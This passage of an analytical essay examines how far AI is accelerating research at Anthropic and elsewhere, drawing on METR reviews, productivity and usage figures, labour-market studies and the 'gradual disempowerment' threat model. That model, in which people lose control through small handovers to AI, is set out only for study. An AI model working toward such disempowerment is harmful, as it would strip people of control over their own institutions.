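
Anthropic did have the data, but METR (2026) had already criticised how it used them. METR's May 2026 review of the company's February risk report found that the evidence didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, and had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. That oversight is a version of the mistake in the recognition argument, since it treats full replacement of the researcher as the only change worth watching for.

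METR then reviewed Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It also judged that the public version of the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

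If the July models had crossed the threshold, almost four months passed before METR said so publicly. This is the closest thing to a measured recognition lag for AI in 2026, and it relies less on hindsight because the threshold already existed. The estimate is still shaky because METR claims only that the crossing was plausible.

A company can also publicly understate what it knows. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that publishing exactly what drives the speedup could give other developers a road map. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI is speeding up research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much" (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the low public figure reflects secrecy.

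### How can staff feel twelve times as productive if progress only doubled?

In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because faster individuals don't make the company faster by the same amount.

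The second reason can be worked out roughly. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model of Greenblatt's in which progress depends on research labour, whether by people or AI, and on the computing power available for experiments:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

With 12 times the labour and the same computing power, progress would be only 3.9 times as fast, because researchers would have to queue to test their ideas. Doubling the pace would take 3.5 times the labour. So if METR's estimate is right and computing power didn't change, most of the gap between 12 and 2 would be exaggeration, but some would be real productivity that the company couldn't use.

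METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that the share is below half, because a company whose researchers get faster has a good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, and that power produces some of the progress. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument concerns the power used for experiments.

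The disagreement is partly about how much of the speed-up to attribute to AI. If labour and computing power both double, progress doubles, whereas doubling labour alone raises it by only 46 per cent. But if the company bought the extra computers because AI had made its researchers faster, the gain from those computers is also an indirect effect of AI. The distinction matters more to a regulator, who could restrict the computers, than to someone asking whether progress has sped up.

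Outsiders may find such questions harder to settle in future. In an update of 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

### Can usage figures show whether AI will remain an assistant?

People at Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to do the rating. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, but it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

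A task can pass quickly from people to a machine. The number of questions that new employees at Anthropic asked Andy Jones fell by 80 per cent in the six months from December 2024, halving about every two and a half months. Someone who reviewed his workload once a year could have found nothing unusual one winter and hardly any questions left the next.

But Jones noticed the change as it happened, so his story is better evidence that a task can disappear quickly than that people are slow to notice.

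The software industry as a whole has changed much less. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* describes a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard, who analysed records from 2021 to March 2026 from more than 700 software companies with over 700,000 employees. After the companies introduced AI coding agents, their staff and agents wrote 30 per cent more lines of code, but there was no statistically significant change in how fast the companies finished planned tasks and product features.

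Checking the code took up much of the gain. The time from proposing a change to adding it to the product rose by 49 per cent, and the share of proposals that reviewers wanted corrected almost doubled. Companies had 14 per cent more of their staff reviewing code. Although 95 per cent of the companies had introduced agents, the agents submitted only 10.8 per cent of the proposed changes.

This supports *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy slowly, even if its abilities improve fast, because organisations take a long time to adapt. On that view, workers who see little change so far are mostly right. The steam-driven factories that waited decades to electrify are a precedent. But Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026 and average over several generations of AI tools, so a recent improvement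 would barely show in them.

Neither set of figures can show whether AI will remain an assistant or is only one for now. In February 2026, Anthropic's data would have shown AI leading almost none of the research, which looks like a stable partnership, but six months later AI led a quarter of it.

The trend is more informative, but different projections fit the two published figures equally well. If the share rises by another 25 percentage points every six months, AI will lead about half the work in February 2027. If the odds of AI leading a piece of work keep growing at the same rate, which gives an S-curve like the one for chess results, the share will be over 90 per cent by then.

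Knowing what happens without the person would help more. If reviewers still find many faults in code written by AI, as Chen and Stratton's data suggest, they are still needed. If they began to approve nearly everything and the products got no worse, their work would be at risk even if agents still submitted only a tenth of the changes. A usage figure for one task also leaves out the rest of the job, as it does for radiologists.

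### Do people move the goalposts or discover more work?

When AI passes a test that was once thought to require general intelligence, people often decide that the test didn't mean much. Supporters of the recognition argument see this as a refusal to accept the evidence. *The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 Second Thoughts essay, argues instead that people can't see the full size of some problems until they have solved the first parts, so progress raises the estimate of how much work remains.

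The essay's main example is the self-driving car. Engineers couldn't learn about rubbish blowing across the road until their cars could stay in a lane, and they had to deal with the rubbish before their cars could drive far enough to meet fire engines. Hardly anyone had predicted that people would disable the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, or that one would drive into wet concrete. Similarly, nobody could see how little general ability chess required until a machine played it well.

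On this account, moving the goalposts can be an honest correction. The account explains the case of chess well, and also why a developer might not notice how much of the job was review until AI took over the coding.

But newly discovered work can run out. In 2023, the essay described self-driving cars as still not ready for general use, 16 years after a promising public trial. By the end of 2024, the robotaxi company Waymo was carrying passengers in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. The essay also described language models as succeeding at tasks that a qualified person could finish in a few minutes. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 can complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours.

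The two explanations predict different objections. Someone who has discovered more work should be able to name a specific thing the machine can't do and accept the result if it later succeeds, while someone resisting the evidence will keep finding new reasons that have little to do with the work. McCandlish's summary of METR's findings, that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, could be either kind of objection. It would be easier to judge if he had listed those contributions and said what would count as making them.

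Fixing the test in advance would help, but METR's uncertainty about Anthropic's early-warning threshold shows that even this may not settle the matter.

### Are young people avoiding jobs that AI might take?

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen track young workers' employment in research known as "Canaries". Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, reports that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

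The number of workers in their early twenties, like the number of foals, responds quickly to a change because the whole group is new. But it doesn't show whether the change came from employers or from young people. Employers may be hiring fewer beginners because AI does the simple work that beginners used to start on, or young people may be staying away because they expect the job to disappear. Higher interest rates or cuts after the pandemic hiring boom could also have hit the same occupations, in which case AI might have little to do with the gap.

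Salman (2025), in *End of the Road?*, provides the best evidence that young people might be staying away. He studied American truck drivers, few of whom have yet lost work to self-driving vehicles. His model compares the value of staying in an occupation with that of moving to another. A worker stays if

w₁ / (r + δ) ≥ w₂ / r − c

where w₁ is the pay in the current job, w₂ the pay in the alternative, r the interest rate, δ the yearly risk of displacement as the worker sees it, and c the cost of switching.

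Suppose trucking pays $60,000 a year, another job pays $50,000, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. With no risk of displacement, a lifetime of trucking is worth $1.2 million and the other job $1 million. If drivers come to see a 2 per cent yearly risk of displacement, trucking is worth only $857,000. A newcomer will choose the other job. A driver who would lose $200,000 by switching compares $857,000 with $800,000 and stays. A small change in beliefs can therefore stop people entering a trade without persuading anyone to leave. This calculation leaves out anything displaced drivers earn afterwards, so it exaggerates the effect.

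Salman found that in California, the share of people with a commercial driving licence fell by 0.6 to 1 percentage point more in areas where Waymo ran its robotaxis than elsewhere in the same county. But Waymo didn't choose its areas at random, and they may have been losing truck drivers anyway.

He therefore also looked at New York State, where none of these robotaxis operated, and used Facebook data to see which neighbourhoods had residents with many friends in the robotaxi areas. The share of commercial drivers fell further in those neighbourhoods. A typical difference in the number of such friendships (one standard deviation) went with a fall of 0.23 percentage points, or 9 per cent of the average share. Among younger drivers the fall was 0.41 points. Salman found no similar effect for bus drivers or local delivery drivers, whose jobs are harder to automate, or for friendships with people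 in cities that had no large robotaxi trials.

New York neighbourhoods whose residents have many friends in San Francisco may still differ from others in unmeasured ways, and robotaxis differ from trucks. But the drivers who remained also behaved as if they were worried, working longer hours and taking out fewer mortgages than nearby drivers with less exposure. A mortgage is a long commitment, so the decision to take one out is better evidence of what someone expects than a survey answer.

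Cavounidis and colleagues' model of teamsters predicts the larger effect among the young, although they didn't find it among today's youngest truckers. Salman suggests that workers' own choices may also explain an important part of the fall in young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI.

Timing makes it less likely that young people avoided jobs that need a particular degree because of AI. Most people aged 22 to 25 in 2026 chose what to study between about 2019 and 2022, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They could hardly have avoided studying computer science because of it, though they could have looked for other work after graduating. Employers, by contrast, could cut hiring at once. Young people could also react quickly when a job needed little training, as in customer service.

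The employment gap alone is consistent with either explanation, but pay would help to separate them. If young people are avoiding an occupation, employers should have to offer beginners more, as they did for teamsters, and Salman finds that drivers' real earnings rose with their exposure to robotaxis. If employers are cutting jobs, beginners' pay should stagnate and each vacancy should attract more applicants. Chen and Stratton found no significant link between AI use and total employment at the software companies they studied, but a fall among beginners could be too small to show up in the total.

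### Could people see every step and still not respond?

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their societies through a long series of small handovers to AI, without a sudden takeover. They argue that companies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and take part. If AI filled most of these roles, these institutions would have less reason to serve people. People may not appreciate how much this dependence protects them, because they have never lived without it.

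Economic growth could hide the change. Labour has earned about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century. If GDP doubled from $100 to $200 while labour's share fell to 35 per cent, workers' total income would still rise from $60 to $70. Most people might feel better off, even though the economy would depend on them far less. The change would show up in labour's share of income, but not in wages or growth.

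Expecting AI to replace workers could speed up the replacement. If people think AI will soon do a job, they have less reason to train for it, and companies have less reason to teach them. That leaves fewer skilled people and strengthens the case for using AI. Kulveit and colleagues call this *anticipatory disinvestment*. Salman describes a similar loop in trucking, where a shortage of drivers raises pay and makes automation more attractive. Recognising the shift early might therefore protect individual workers but also make the replacement happen sooner.

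Much of this argument is about response rather than recognition. A company that keeps people in charge when its rivals don't could go out of business, so its managers may hand over decisions to AI even if they understand where this leads. The companies that gain would also have more money to influence laws and public opinion. The paper offers no data showing that this is happening, and labour's stable share of income over the last century counts against the idea that automation alone causes it. The argument depends on AI being able to do nearly all the work that people do, unlike earlier machines.

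The AI companies' behaviour in 2026 is a small test of whether people act on what they see. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic also committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Katja Grace expects partial steps like these before everybody agrees there is a danger, and these came without any single event that settled the argument.

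They had no obvious effect on the pace. METR estimated that in October, a month after Amodei's appeal, Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as before. A month is too short to judge him by, and a company that slowed down alone could fall behind. Anthropic was also preparing to sell its shares to the public, which gave it a reason to keep improving its models. But delay matters more at the new pace, because about as much progress now happens in one month as happened in two a year earlier.
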